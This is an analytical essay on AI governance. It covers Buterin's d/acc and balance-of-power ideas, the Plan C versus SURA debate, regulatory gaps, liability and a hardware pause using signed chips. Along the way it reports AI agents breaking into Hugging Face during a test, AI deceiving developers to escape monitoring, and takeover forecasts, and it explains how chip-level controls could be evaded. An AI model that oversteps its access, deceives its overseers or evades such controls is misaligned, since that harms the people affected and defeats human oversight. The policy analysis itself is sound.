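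Supporters of d/acc want to reduce the need for a protector by spreading defenses that everyone can use. Buterin presents this as a complement to spreading power more widely, because a world with many strong actors is safe only if they cannot easily destroy one another. The argument holds only where these defenses work. If nobody could block a weapon, people would still want a protector, and d/acc's supporters could only try to limit what the protector controlled.

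### What "Balance of Power" proposes

Buterin fears three forces that have also driven most human progress: big business, big government and what he calls the big mob. By the big mob he means a civil society whose once independent groups have united behind one leader or against one enemy. He wants a government to provide known rules under which people can settle their disputes, and not to pursue goals of its own. He also wants competition both within each force and between them.

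His argument about business concerns size more than greed. Suppose lobbying for a change in the law costs $2 million, and the change would raise every company's revenue by 1 percent. A company with revenue of $100 million would gain $1 million, so it has no reason to pay. A company ten times as large would gain $10 million and would probably pay. Ten small companies could pool their money, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Large companies will therefore try to change their surroundings more often than small ones, even if their owners are no greedier.

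Distance and internal quarrels used to slow large organizations down. Automation weakens both limits, because a few people can now run a worldwide service without hiring managers in every country. Buterin also fears that the three forces are merging. He complains that technology executives who used to stay away from government now push it toward their own goals. In return, he says, they have made the world's most powerful government even stronger.

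Buterin's solution, as quoted by the crypto exchange MEXC, is to "mandate more diffusion." He cites several policies that already do this. The European Union requires phones to use a common charging port. China has made foreign companies share technology with local partners. Copyleft software licenses let anyone reuse a program but require people who distribute their own versions to share the code. Buterin also supports banning contracts that stop employees from moving to a competitor, although a court struck down the US government's national ban in 2024 before it took effect.

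He would go further and tax products according to how closed they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology. He also suggests taxing patents and other intellectual property on their value. In the usual form of this tax, owners name the value themselves and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Naming a lower price reduces the tax but increases the risk of losing the patent.

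These measures spread different things. A common charging port lets customers use any company's cable, but the phone's maker still controls the phone's software. An engineer who changes jobs can take years of practical knowledge to a competitor, which does much more to weaken a monopoly. China's rules spread know-how between countries, but they may also strengthen the companies that a powerful government can most easily direct. Most of these policies also need a government strong enough to impose them on the largest companies, and Buterin wants to restrain such governments too.

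Adversarial interoperability avoids some of this dependence on governments. The term comes from the writer Cory Doctorow and means making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission. One example is cheap ink that another company makes for a brand-name printer. Buterin suggests alternative apps for social networks, which would let people stay in touch with their friends while choosing which posts to see. The network would keep its users but lose much of its control over them. A company can block the app or sue its makers, so the approach still depends on what courts allow.

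It is less clear how to apply either remedy to physical things. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026) summarizes a reading group's discussion of the limits of applying "software thinking" to atoms. Anyone can copy a program almost for free, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars. A law could force the owner to publish the factory's designs without giving anyone else the means to use them.

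Buterin compares his plan with the economist Thomas Piketty's proposal for a global wealth tax. He prefers to spread the means of production instead of money, because a wealth tax might restrain billionaires but would do nothing about an authoritarian government. He also wants every project to have a "decentralization model" alongside its business model. His example is Lido, a service that manages about 24 percent of the ether, Ethereum's currency, that people lock up to help run the network. Buterin thinks this share worries people less than it otherwise would, because dozens of operators run Lido and the owners of the ether can veto its decisions. He co-founded Ethereum, so he is judging part of his own network, but he says even Lido should never manage all the locked-up ether.

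### The case for keeping Plan C alive

In autumn 2026, the debate over who should hold power turned to what people inside AI companies should do. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*, a criticism of people who call on AI developers to stop at once, whatever their rivals do. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if the race will go on without them, that their safety-minded employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on.

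Alexander calls a global pause Plan A, considers it the best outcome and wants people to work for it. In March 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, he complained that critics kept falsely claiming a pause would have to be unilateral. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail. His Plan C covers strategies without a global pause, in which safety-minded companies keep a lead and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals fit human values. As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument, a large share of the futures in which things go well depend on Plan C, so people should pursue the pause without wrecking the alternative. If every worried employee resigned, the race would continue without them.

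How good a bet this is depends on how well Plan C would work. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90 percent chance of success. He started from his overall estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and reasoned that carrying out the plan very well would cut the danger to a little less than half. Habryka found it wild to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander's figure assumes an unusually good version of the plan, so it is weaker evidence of what real companies would achieve.

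A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two disagree. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, and a pause leads to a good outcome 95 percent of the time. Without a pause, Plan C succeeds 75 percent of the time, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 77 percent. Now suppose a campaign of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 20 percent but lowers Plan C's chance to 70 percent. The overall chance falls to 75 percent, so with these numbers Alexander is right to oppose the campaign.

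But if Plan C has only a 30 percent chance of success, and the campaign lowers that to 25 percent, the overall chance rises from about 37 to 39 percent, so the same campaign with the same effects is now worth supporting. People who expect Plan C to fail should accept more damage to it in return for a better chance of a pause.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, and that many of the good futures depend on Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that the two plans conflict as often as Alexander thinks, and expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, though he is unsure. For example, a well-publicized resignation might make the managers who stay take safety more seriously. He also denies that any consensus exists in favor of SURA. He rejects the excuse that someone else would build a dangerous AI anyway, and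 says that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason.

Mowshowitz also argues, in *Being Against Handoverism*, that most AI companies have no workable alternative to handing control of the world to their AI systems, though they say they do not want to. Even if a superintelligence were aligned, its makers could then hold enormous power with no agreed way to give it up. This is a particular problem for Plan C, because a small group would hold that power when everyone had to decide.

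Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, weakens the choice that Alexander presents by proposing a third option. One leading company would stop its research on more capable systems, define the pause in its own terms, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume the research if others did not follow. If the company were nine months ahead and waited three months for a response, a failed pause would lose it a third of its lead, whereas under SURA it would lose all of it. Irving adds that a promise to pause only if others do is not necessarily easier to obtain, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His own proposal has a similar weakness, since someone must decide whether the others have followed.

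### Buterin's reply to Alexander

Buterin begins with Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, one of which distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. A good argument is the first kind, because strong evidence is easier to find for true claims, while violence is the second. Buterin adds that both sides in most conflicts sincerely believe they are right, so people should act in ways that would still make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because a secret lead in AI would be just as useful to a careless or cruel company as to a careful one.

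He traces the plan to the AI community around San Francisco, which he thinks has moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he contrasts present arguments about which company or country should control AI with an older enthusiasm for open-source software and open internet protocols. This shift may explain why Plan C appeals to people at leading companies, but it does not show that the plan would fail, because a small coalition could be right that a larger one would never agree in time.

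Buterin's more practical objection is that Plan C requires several uncertain things to go right. According to EconoTimes, he says that someone must be able to align a powerful system, that its capabilities must be separable from its safety properties, and that the leading company must keep control in a high-pressure race. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all three would hold about half the time. To reach Alexander's 90 percent, each would need a chance of about 97 percent. This calculation may be too pessimistic because the conditions are probably linked, since a company that is good at alignment may also be good at keeping control, but Alexander's figure still requires high confidence in each condition.

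The plan could also defeat itself if several companies adopted it. Each would regard the others' progress as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public, and would have reasons to keep its work secret and trust fewer people. Buterin also expects the winners to share too little. He argues that the leading companies' plans for distributing the wealth from AI concentrate on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. A government could fix this problem by treaty more easily than the rivalry between companies, because a treaty on wealth does not require anyone to slow down.

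This is partly why Buterin sympathizes with open-weight companies in China and elsewhere. US officials accuse some of them of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He has a hard time taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously, because distillation resembles the adversarial interoperability he recommends: a smaller company uses a closed product to make an alternative without permission. Distillation helps countries that would otherwise depend on a few American firms, but it also shortens the lead that Plan C needs.

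### Splitting a model among countries

Buterin also considers what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights. EconoTimes describes his proposal for a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights, or trained parameters, among several jurisdictions. A model processes text in a series of steps, so each country could hold the weights for some of the steps and send its partial results to the next country. No country could run the whole model by itself, and outsiders would not have to rely on a single organization's assurance that the model was behaving well.

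The design has to balance the risk of misuse against the risk of blocking good uses. Suppose three countries hold the parts, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse the model. If all three must cooperate to run it, the chance that they all want to misuse it is 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single holder. But if each also has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing a good use, at least one refuses 27 percent of the time. With a cryptographic scheme that let any two of the three run the model, the chance of misuse and the chance of blocking a good use would both be 2.8 percent.

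These figures assume that the countries judge independently, so three close allies would offer much less protection. The company that trained the model could also keep a secret copy, so inspectors would have to watch the training as well as the storage. In 2023, Buterin worried that a multinational AI consortium would become a minimal world government. A split model would partly resemble such a government, because a few countries would control something everyone else needed. But each holder could block the others, which makes it easier to stop a dangerous use than to start one.

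Buterin's first option for employees who consider their work too dangerous is SURA, which means leaving and explaining why in public. He also suggests moving to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leaving the field quietly. None of these options requires employees to believe that their own company would use a decisive lead well.

### Is Plan C the same as a nationalist race?

Buterin says Plan C and openly nationalist racing are functionally "basically the exact same thing." He thinks both rest on the builders' belief that they are the good guys. The table compares Buterin's summary of Plan C with the plainest form of a nationalist race, in which one country wants to stay ahead permanently.

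| Stage | Nationalist race | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Widen the country's lead | Widen the lead of safety-minded companies |
| If rivals offer a pause that inspectors can verify | Refuse, because it would give up the lead | Accept, because a global pause is the first choice |
| When AI is about to become extremely dangerous | Keep going | Pause together and work on alignment |
| When rivals are about to catch up | Use the lead to stay ahead | Release the aligned AI |
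| What outsiders can see today | Spending, hiring and new models | Spending, hiring and new models |

The plans therefore differ in what their supporters intend, and they would lead to different choices if someone offered a real pause. Alexander insists on this difference in a reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He would most like a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. "Exactly the same" is too strong a description of his plan because he would rather not race.

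Buterin's claim works much better as a description of how the race looks from outside. An official in Beijing can see that an American company is speeding up, but not whether it will stop at the critical moment. If the official wrongly assumes it will stop, China could fall permanently behind, so the safe response is to speed up too. Plan C can therefore cause the race it was meant to win, whatever its supporters intend.

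A company could show how its version of Plan C differs from a nationalist race. It could publish which test results would make it pause, admit inspectors who can report publicly whether it has paused, and give someone else the legal power to stop it. Each step would require it to give up some secrecy or some of its lead. If it refused all of them, outsiders would have little reason to treat its plan differently from a nationalist race.

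Buterin's moral test also has a gap, because it considers only what happens when every company follows the same rule. If they all followed SURA, nobody would build the dangerous AI, whereas if they all followed Plan C, they would race. SURA does better by that test, but it could still do badly if a few companies broke it, which is Alexander's worry. Irving's conditional pause does better than either when some companies don't comply, because all the companies stop if they all follow it, and one that finds itself pausing alone can resume.

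*Galaxy brain resistance*, an earlier essay, gives Buterin a stronger reason for distrusting Plan C. In it, Buterin (2025) asks how easily people can misuse a style of argument to justify whatever they already wanted to do. One of his examples is the argument that people should hasten full automation of the economy because it is inevitable. "Someone worse will build it first" is easy to misuse in the same way, since every AI company can say it and would earn a great deal of money by acting on it. The claim could still be true, but the potential for misuse suggests asking a company what evidence would persuade it to stop, and checking whether it has ever given up anything on that basis.

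### Many competing AIs or a protected lead?

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argues that the safest world would have many AI systems in many hands. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls the concentration of power the greatest risk, a view he connects to family stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship. He thinks broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He also wants developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own. He accepts that open models will cause some damage, as every technology has, but thinks the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism.

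An incident in July 2026 supports part of his case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use the best closed models to repair its defenses because the US government had restricted access to them. It used open models instead, as Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports. The restrictions had kept a useful tool from a defender without stopping the attack. But a closed company could have given Hugging Face the access it needed without publishing any weights. The incident is therefore better evidence for giving more defenders access to closed models than for making model weights public.

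The companies in this debate have money at stake. The same month, 25 companies published a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and the number of signatories soon roughly doubled. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted the letter, and his company sells chips that open models run on. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, warned about AI controlled by a few companies soon after Meta, citing security, had released a closed model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies that open weights necessarily help defenders, and his company sells access to closed models. Il Foglio is right to point out these interests, but both sides have them, so they cannot settle the question.

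Mowshowitz makes the main objection to Naam's view. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he responds to the idea that good people need the same model as bad ones. He calls a world in which attackers and defenders have the same model "the bad scenario", though he considers it worse for attackers to have the better one. He wants defenders to have a head start, which matters most where repairs are slow. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues would not spread tools that favor offense and could cause a catastrophe. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz adds that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

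Diffusion can also intensify a race. In the formula for a lead, 1 + g/d, faster diffusion lowers the leader's advantage. That helps if the danger is tyranny, but Plan C treats the lead as time to make AI safe. A company that is a year ahead can spend six months on alignment and still be first. If rivals can copy its work within three months, the same six months would put it behind. Mandatory diffusion therefore reduces both the winner's power and the time anyone can spend on caution without falling behind. Buterin has also proposed a hardware pause, which would provide time for caution by limiting everyone's computing power.

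Some of Naam's arguments apply even without open weights. He says that several competing companies with closed models are already substantially better than one, and that open weights add to the benefit. A customer who can switch among five companies has some protection from each of them, while criminals still face each company's safeguards. Companies could also check one another's models without publishing weights, though these checks would be less useful if one model had been trained on another's answers, because the two may share flaws.

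Buterin suggests another way to keep access broad, which is to restrict what a model can do rather than who may use it. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he welcomed Moonshot's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. He considers this far less harmful than restricting access, which he fears would lead to a society of identity checks and surveillance. People's credentials and nationality would then decide whether they are second-, third- or fourth-class citizens. Leaving out the data makes misuse harder, but it cannot rule it out when anyone can train the published model further. A model that can read code well enough to help defenders find flaws is also easier to train for attacks.

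Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. The risk would then depend heavily on how many people held such a model. If each holder had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be about 0.3 percent with three holders and above 99.9 percent with 10,000. If no single model can do that much harm, having 10,000 holders is mostly a protection against power being concentrated in three.

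## Why do regulatory gaps matter, and what rules would d/acc put in them?

Regulatory gaps matter because defenses take years to build, and a dangerous technology may arrive first if no rule slows it down. Buterin would fill the gaps with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would add a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two. Both ideas cover cases that present AI laws miss, but the hardware plan would take years to install.

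### If the threat arrives first

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defenses may come too late. In his 2025 account, AI safety researchers expected AI to match people in about three years and to become superintelligent about three years after that. They argued that governments would therefore also have to slow down dangerous work, through rules that "may make powerful people upset". In reply, Buterin set out the regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

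The criticism follows from d/acc's own concern with the order in which technologies arrive. If a set of defenses needs 12 years to spread and the attack it should stop is six years away, supporters would have to build twice as fast to be ready in time. If a rule delayed the attack by three years, they would have to build only a third faster.

Some experts now expect much less time than that. Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method for training AI on people's judgments and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s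 November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Christiano would probably slow AI development now instead of waiting for a clear emergency. AI companies' security is weak, so if one built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal it. A late pause would then help the thief by stopping the careful company. Better computer security, which d/acc already favors, would make a pause safer.

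These are one expert's judgments, and they depend heavily on how much AI will speed up its own development. The case for slowing down does not require them to be right. In his November 2026 essay, Vitalik Buterin describes people who think superintelligence may be less than three years away. They also expect AI to strain computer security, physical security, politics and biosecurity very soon, even if it never takes over completely, and they think society needs much more time to adapt. The evidence on hacking supports the prediction of near-term strain far better than it supports any forecast of a takeover, and that strain alone would make delay valuable.

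The US Congress had still not passed the controls that many of those giving these warnings wanted. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Rules that measure the wrong thing

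A law has to define which AI systems it covers, and developers may change how they build AI faster than lawmakers can change the definition. Buterin's example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety measures, including testing, for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model). Developers who took too little care would have been liable for the resulting harm. Many critics called the bill a threat to open-source software, but Buterin disagreed because he thought even Llama 3, Meta's large open-weight model, probably cost too little to be covered.

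On reflection, he saw that the bill had a bigger problem. It was fitted too closely to the AI of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model, V3, for about $6 million. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also shifted spending from training to use, because they work longer on each question. A threshold based on training cost can miss both changes.

Buterin's comparison is a little unfair to the bill. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The bill also had a second threshold, for computing power, which a state agency could have revised from 2027. But the problem he describes affects laws now in force.

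The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

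Regulators can partly correct for this. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. They will have to act often. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds.

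OpenAI has suggested a measure that depends less on cost. In December 2026, thezvi reported that the company had published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track and pace progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and cheap training would not hide an improvement. But training after the base-model stage can teach a model to hack, and more time on each question can make it better at solving problems, without changing the base model's perplexity. Direct tests of dangerous skills come closer to what the public needs to know, provided someone other than the developer can run them.

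### Rules that start too late

Suppose a governor signs a law and the first audits take place 18 months later. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 22-fold in that time, for example from one hour to 22 hours. If it doubles every five months, it would still grow 12-fold. The auditors would be using rules that lawmakers wrote for much weaker systems, although danger does not increase in proportion to task length.

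Real regulatory delays are about this long. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers safety at the largest AI developers, in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between those dates.

The EU has postponed part of its AI law. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment moved them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The delay does not affect the separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began in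 August 2025 and matter more for the dangers that most concern d/acc.

A law can also start to apply too late in a system's development. The EU's act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered it. SB 53 does better, because it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But under SB 53, a loss of control alone counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI system that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that damaged only another company's computers might meet neither condition.

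### Rules that stop at a border

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Frances reports that a "yes" vote on 28 of them would limit construction. These limits can spare a town noise and higher demand for power, but they do little about AI's risks, because a company that one county turns away can build in another.

Countries have the same problem. The EU reduces it by applying its AI Act to any company that offers AI in Europe, wherever the company is based. Few large companies would give up that market. But a developer who never sells there can ignore the act, and so can someone outside Europe who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack a European hospital.

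In biology, thezvi's *AI #188* lists a new California mandate on gene synthesis. Even if every supplier in California checked its customers perfectly, someone could order the DNA for a virus from a place without such a rule, and the virus would not stay there. The mandate still makes an attack harder, especially if the state's suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers, but it protects Californians much less than a worldwide rule would.

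### Rules that exempt the military

Buterin thinks armed forces are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. In his view, the last half-century of biosecurity shows that they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. He expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

The laws support his point about the exemptions. The EU's act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A California company must assess whether its model could help a terrorist build a weapon that kills more than 50 people, but need not assess the same danger from a lawful military program. California lawmakers could not have closed this gap by themselves, because a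 state has little power over the national army.

Private companies build the most capable models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company, so armed forces may not be the most likely source of a disaster. They are more worrying as users of AI than as developers, because they can deploy a system in secret and resist outside inspection.

In September 2026 the White House tried to deal with the leading AI companies by agreement, and technology executives signed an accord at a lunch with the president. thezvi describes the accord as "morally binding". It encouraged AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies and check what they do. OpenAI has since said it will allow them in some form. An agreement like this can begin at once and change quickly, which avoids some of the problems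 with laws. But a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, and the accord doesn't cover companies that never signed it.

### Making people pay for harm

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible for it. Lawmakers do not have to define a dangerous model in advance, because a claim is based on harm that has already happened. Liability treats a cheap model and an expensive one alike if the same carelessness leads to the same harm. Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for this reason.

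Buterin would put liability as close to the user as possible, since the user decides what to do with the AI. Users who had to pay for damage would want systems that respond to their intentions at every step, which he compares to "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that people pilot in Japanese comics. A system that pursued its own projects could leave them paying for something they never chose. Buterin also worries that if companies bore all the liability, they might keep their models closed, check every customer's identity, or refuse to serve whole regions of the world.

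Many users could not pay for the damage they caused, so liability would give them too little reason to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a use of AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a $200,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 million, so the safeguard is worth its price to society. But a user with savings of $100,000 can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $10 and they have no financial reason to buy it. A developer worth $50 billion would face the full $1 million expected loss and would buy the safeguard. A startup worth $1 billion would not, because its expected loss is only $100,000.

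Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer has enough money to be worth suing, so developers would still compete to sell products that protect their customers from lawsuits. This works for ordinary business, but the average customer is the wrong one to consider when the danger comes from a few reckless or malicious people. Buterin accepts that the objection has some force, and he would extend liability to deployers, which offer AI as a service, and to developers, because they have more money and can still do a lot to make a model safe.

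Open-weight models weaken both extensions. Someone who runs a published model on his own computer needs no deployer, and the developer may be abroad. The user may also have removed the developer's safeguards, extra work that Buterin calls a speed bump. He adds that the most powerful models will probably be closed, and that if they are open, deployer liability will do little good but also little harm. The large gap in hacking skill between open and closed models in July 2026 supports his prediction for now. But an open model that could enable a beginner to cause a disaster would be dangerous even if closed models were more capable.

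Buterin also proposes a general principle he calls a tax on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they control what they build, they must use part of that control, perhaps 20 percent, for society's purposes. Applied to AI, this would give the owner of a closed model more duties than the publisher of an open one. The principle fits d/acc's opposition to concentrated power, but a developer that discovered its model could design a virus might escape some of its duties by publishing the weights, which nobody could then recall. To prevent this, the law would have to treat the decision to publish as something the developer controlled.

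His most unusual proposal is to make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Hackers can use open-weight models and work from any country, but they still have to take over someone else's equipment, and its owners are often within a court's jurisdiction. Owners often leave known flaws unfixed, and the threat of a lawsuit would give them a strong reason to patch them.

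The proposal would also punish some victims. Suppose OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to cut off a city's electricity. Hugging Face might have owed compensation for an attack that another company's experiment started. A small hospital could go bankrupt over a flaw that only its software supplier could fix. Lawmakers could limit liability to owners who neglected reasonable precautions, such as installing an available fix. That would be fairer and would keep most of the benefit, because those owners can most easily reduce the danger.

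Liability could also encourage other kinds of defense. Buterin cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as an example in information defense. But he warns against applying liability everywhere, because small inventors benefit from trying things without fear of a lawsuit.

Courts usually act after harm has occurred, which is a serious weakness when the harm may be too large for anyone to repair. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an accident does $1 million of damage, but one in a thousand accidents of the same kind would cost $10 billion. The developer would pay the $1 million plus $10 million for the risk it took. This would give companies a financial reason to reduce the risk of a disaster before one happened. But courts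 would have to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured, and the damages would not restrain a military that ignores the courts.

### How the hardware pause would work

Buterin proposes developing the capability for a hardware pause, which would cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He argues that a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of work under complacency. The hundredfold figure is rhetorical, but the speed of the Covid vaccines shows that urgency can make a large difference.

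Governments could begin by registering industrial AI chips and verifying where they are. Buterin also describes a more advanced design, in which a small secure component in each chip would require new digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The chip would stop running if any of the three signatures were missing or invalid.

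The signatures would not mention any particular chip, so the same three would work on every chip. The three bodies could not publicly authorize an army's data center without also authorizing its rivals' data centers. They might still sign in secret and give the signatures only to the army. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain, where anyone could copy them.

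This all-or-nothing property is the main advantage of Buterin's chips over an ordinary shutdown law. Under such a law, an official can close some data centers and leave others open, and the military will ask for an exemption. To exempt the military from Buterin's system, a factory would have to make chips without the secure component, which he expects random inspections to help detect. A secret factory would still be possible, but it would be much harder to arrange than a legal exemption.

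The plan leaves out consumer hardware, which is why Buterin aims for 90 to 99 percent instead of 100. He does not want spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops, or harsh measures against small countries. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week for permission would be useful, because it would make the public resist extending the scheme to their own computers. Until a crisis, developers could carry on almost as before.

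Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which keep advanced chips from rivals on the assumption that one's own side can be trusted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the economic argument that faster growth can shorten the dangerous period, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin, who would limit everyone equally, thinks this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

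Barnett and Scher want something similar, which they call an Off Switch: the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They argue that even people who doubt their warnings about extinction should want the ability to stop. But they intend to use it for a halt that might last for decades, until researchers can justify confidence that continuing is safe. They acknowledge that such a halt would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They also leave open how governments could use chip controls for so long and which computers governments would need to monitor.

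### How much time would it buy?

A cut in hardware would leave researchers free to find more efficient methods. If a fraction r of the compute remains and efficiency improves e-fold each year, the remaining hardware can do as much as all of it did before the pause after

ln(1/r) / ln(e) years.

The table applies this formula at two constant rates of improvement. It also shows how much the remaining hardware could do after two years, compared with all the hardware at the start.

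| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to offset a 90 percent cut | Years to offset a 99 percent cut | Output after two years, 90 percent cut | Output after two years, 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 90 percent | 9 percent |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 360 percent | 36 percent |

The difference between Buterin's two figures matters because a 90 percent cut would fail before the end of a two-year pause at the faster rate, while a 99 percent cut would last the full two years at either rate.

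The slower rate is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 6-fold rate represents a world where AI itself makes the research much faster. In a real pause, progress might be slower than either rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would take 5.7 years to offset a 90 percent cut.

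The end of the pause would be dangerous too. After two years of 3-fold annual gains, the restarted machines could do nine times as much as when they stopped, or 36 times as much at the 6-fold rate. Governments could avoid a sudden jump by restoring the hardware in stages, but they would need another method to do so, because Buterin's signatures authorize either every chip or none.

Buterin knows that better algorithms erode limits on hardware. Frances reports that in November 2026 Buterin argued that within four years, and probably sooner, today's data centers will be able to do what bigger ones could have done in two years. He used this to show that building fewer data centers would sacrifice little. He added that slowing AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year, because other things also hold research back. The same reasoning implies that a limit on hardware postpones a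 danger without removing it. He had already called both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", since a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

For this reason, Christiano also wants to pause algorithmic progress in the most advanced AI. That would close the largest gap in the table, but it would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. Stopping individuals from doing such research might require the kind of surveillance that d/acc rejects. An agreement among the few companies that run the largest experiments would be less intrusive, but it would miss discoveries made elsewhere. If efficiency kept tripling each year, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, so Barnett and Scher's much longer halt could not rely on limiting chips alone.

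The value of the pause depends on what people do with the time. In two years, many owners could patch known software flaws and many schools could install air-cleaning lamps. But the pause would also switch off the industrial hardware that defenders use to find and repair flaws, because an all-or-nothing design cannot exempt them. Defenders would have to work with ordinary computers, so it would be sensible to build emergency tools that run on a laptop before any pause began.

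### Old chips, evasion and the three keys

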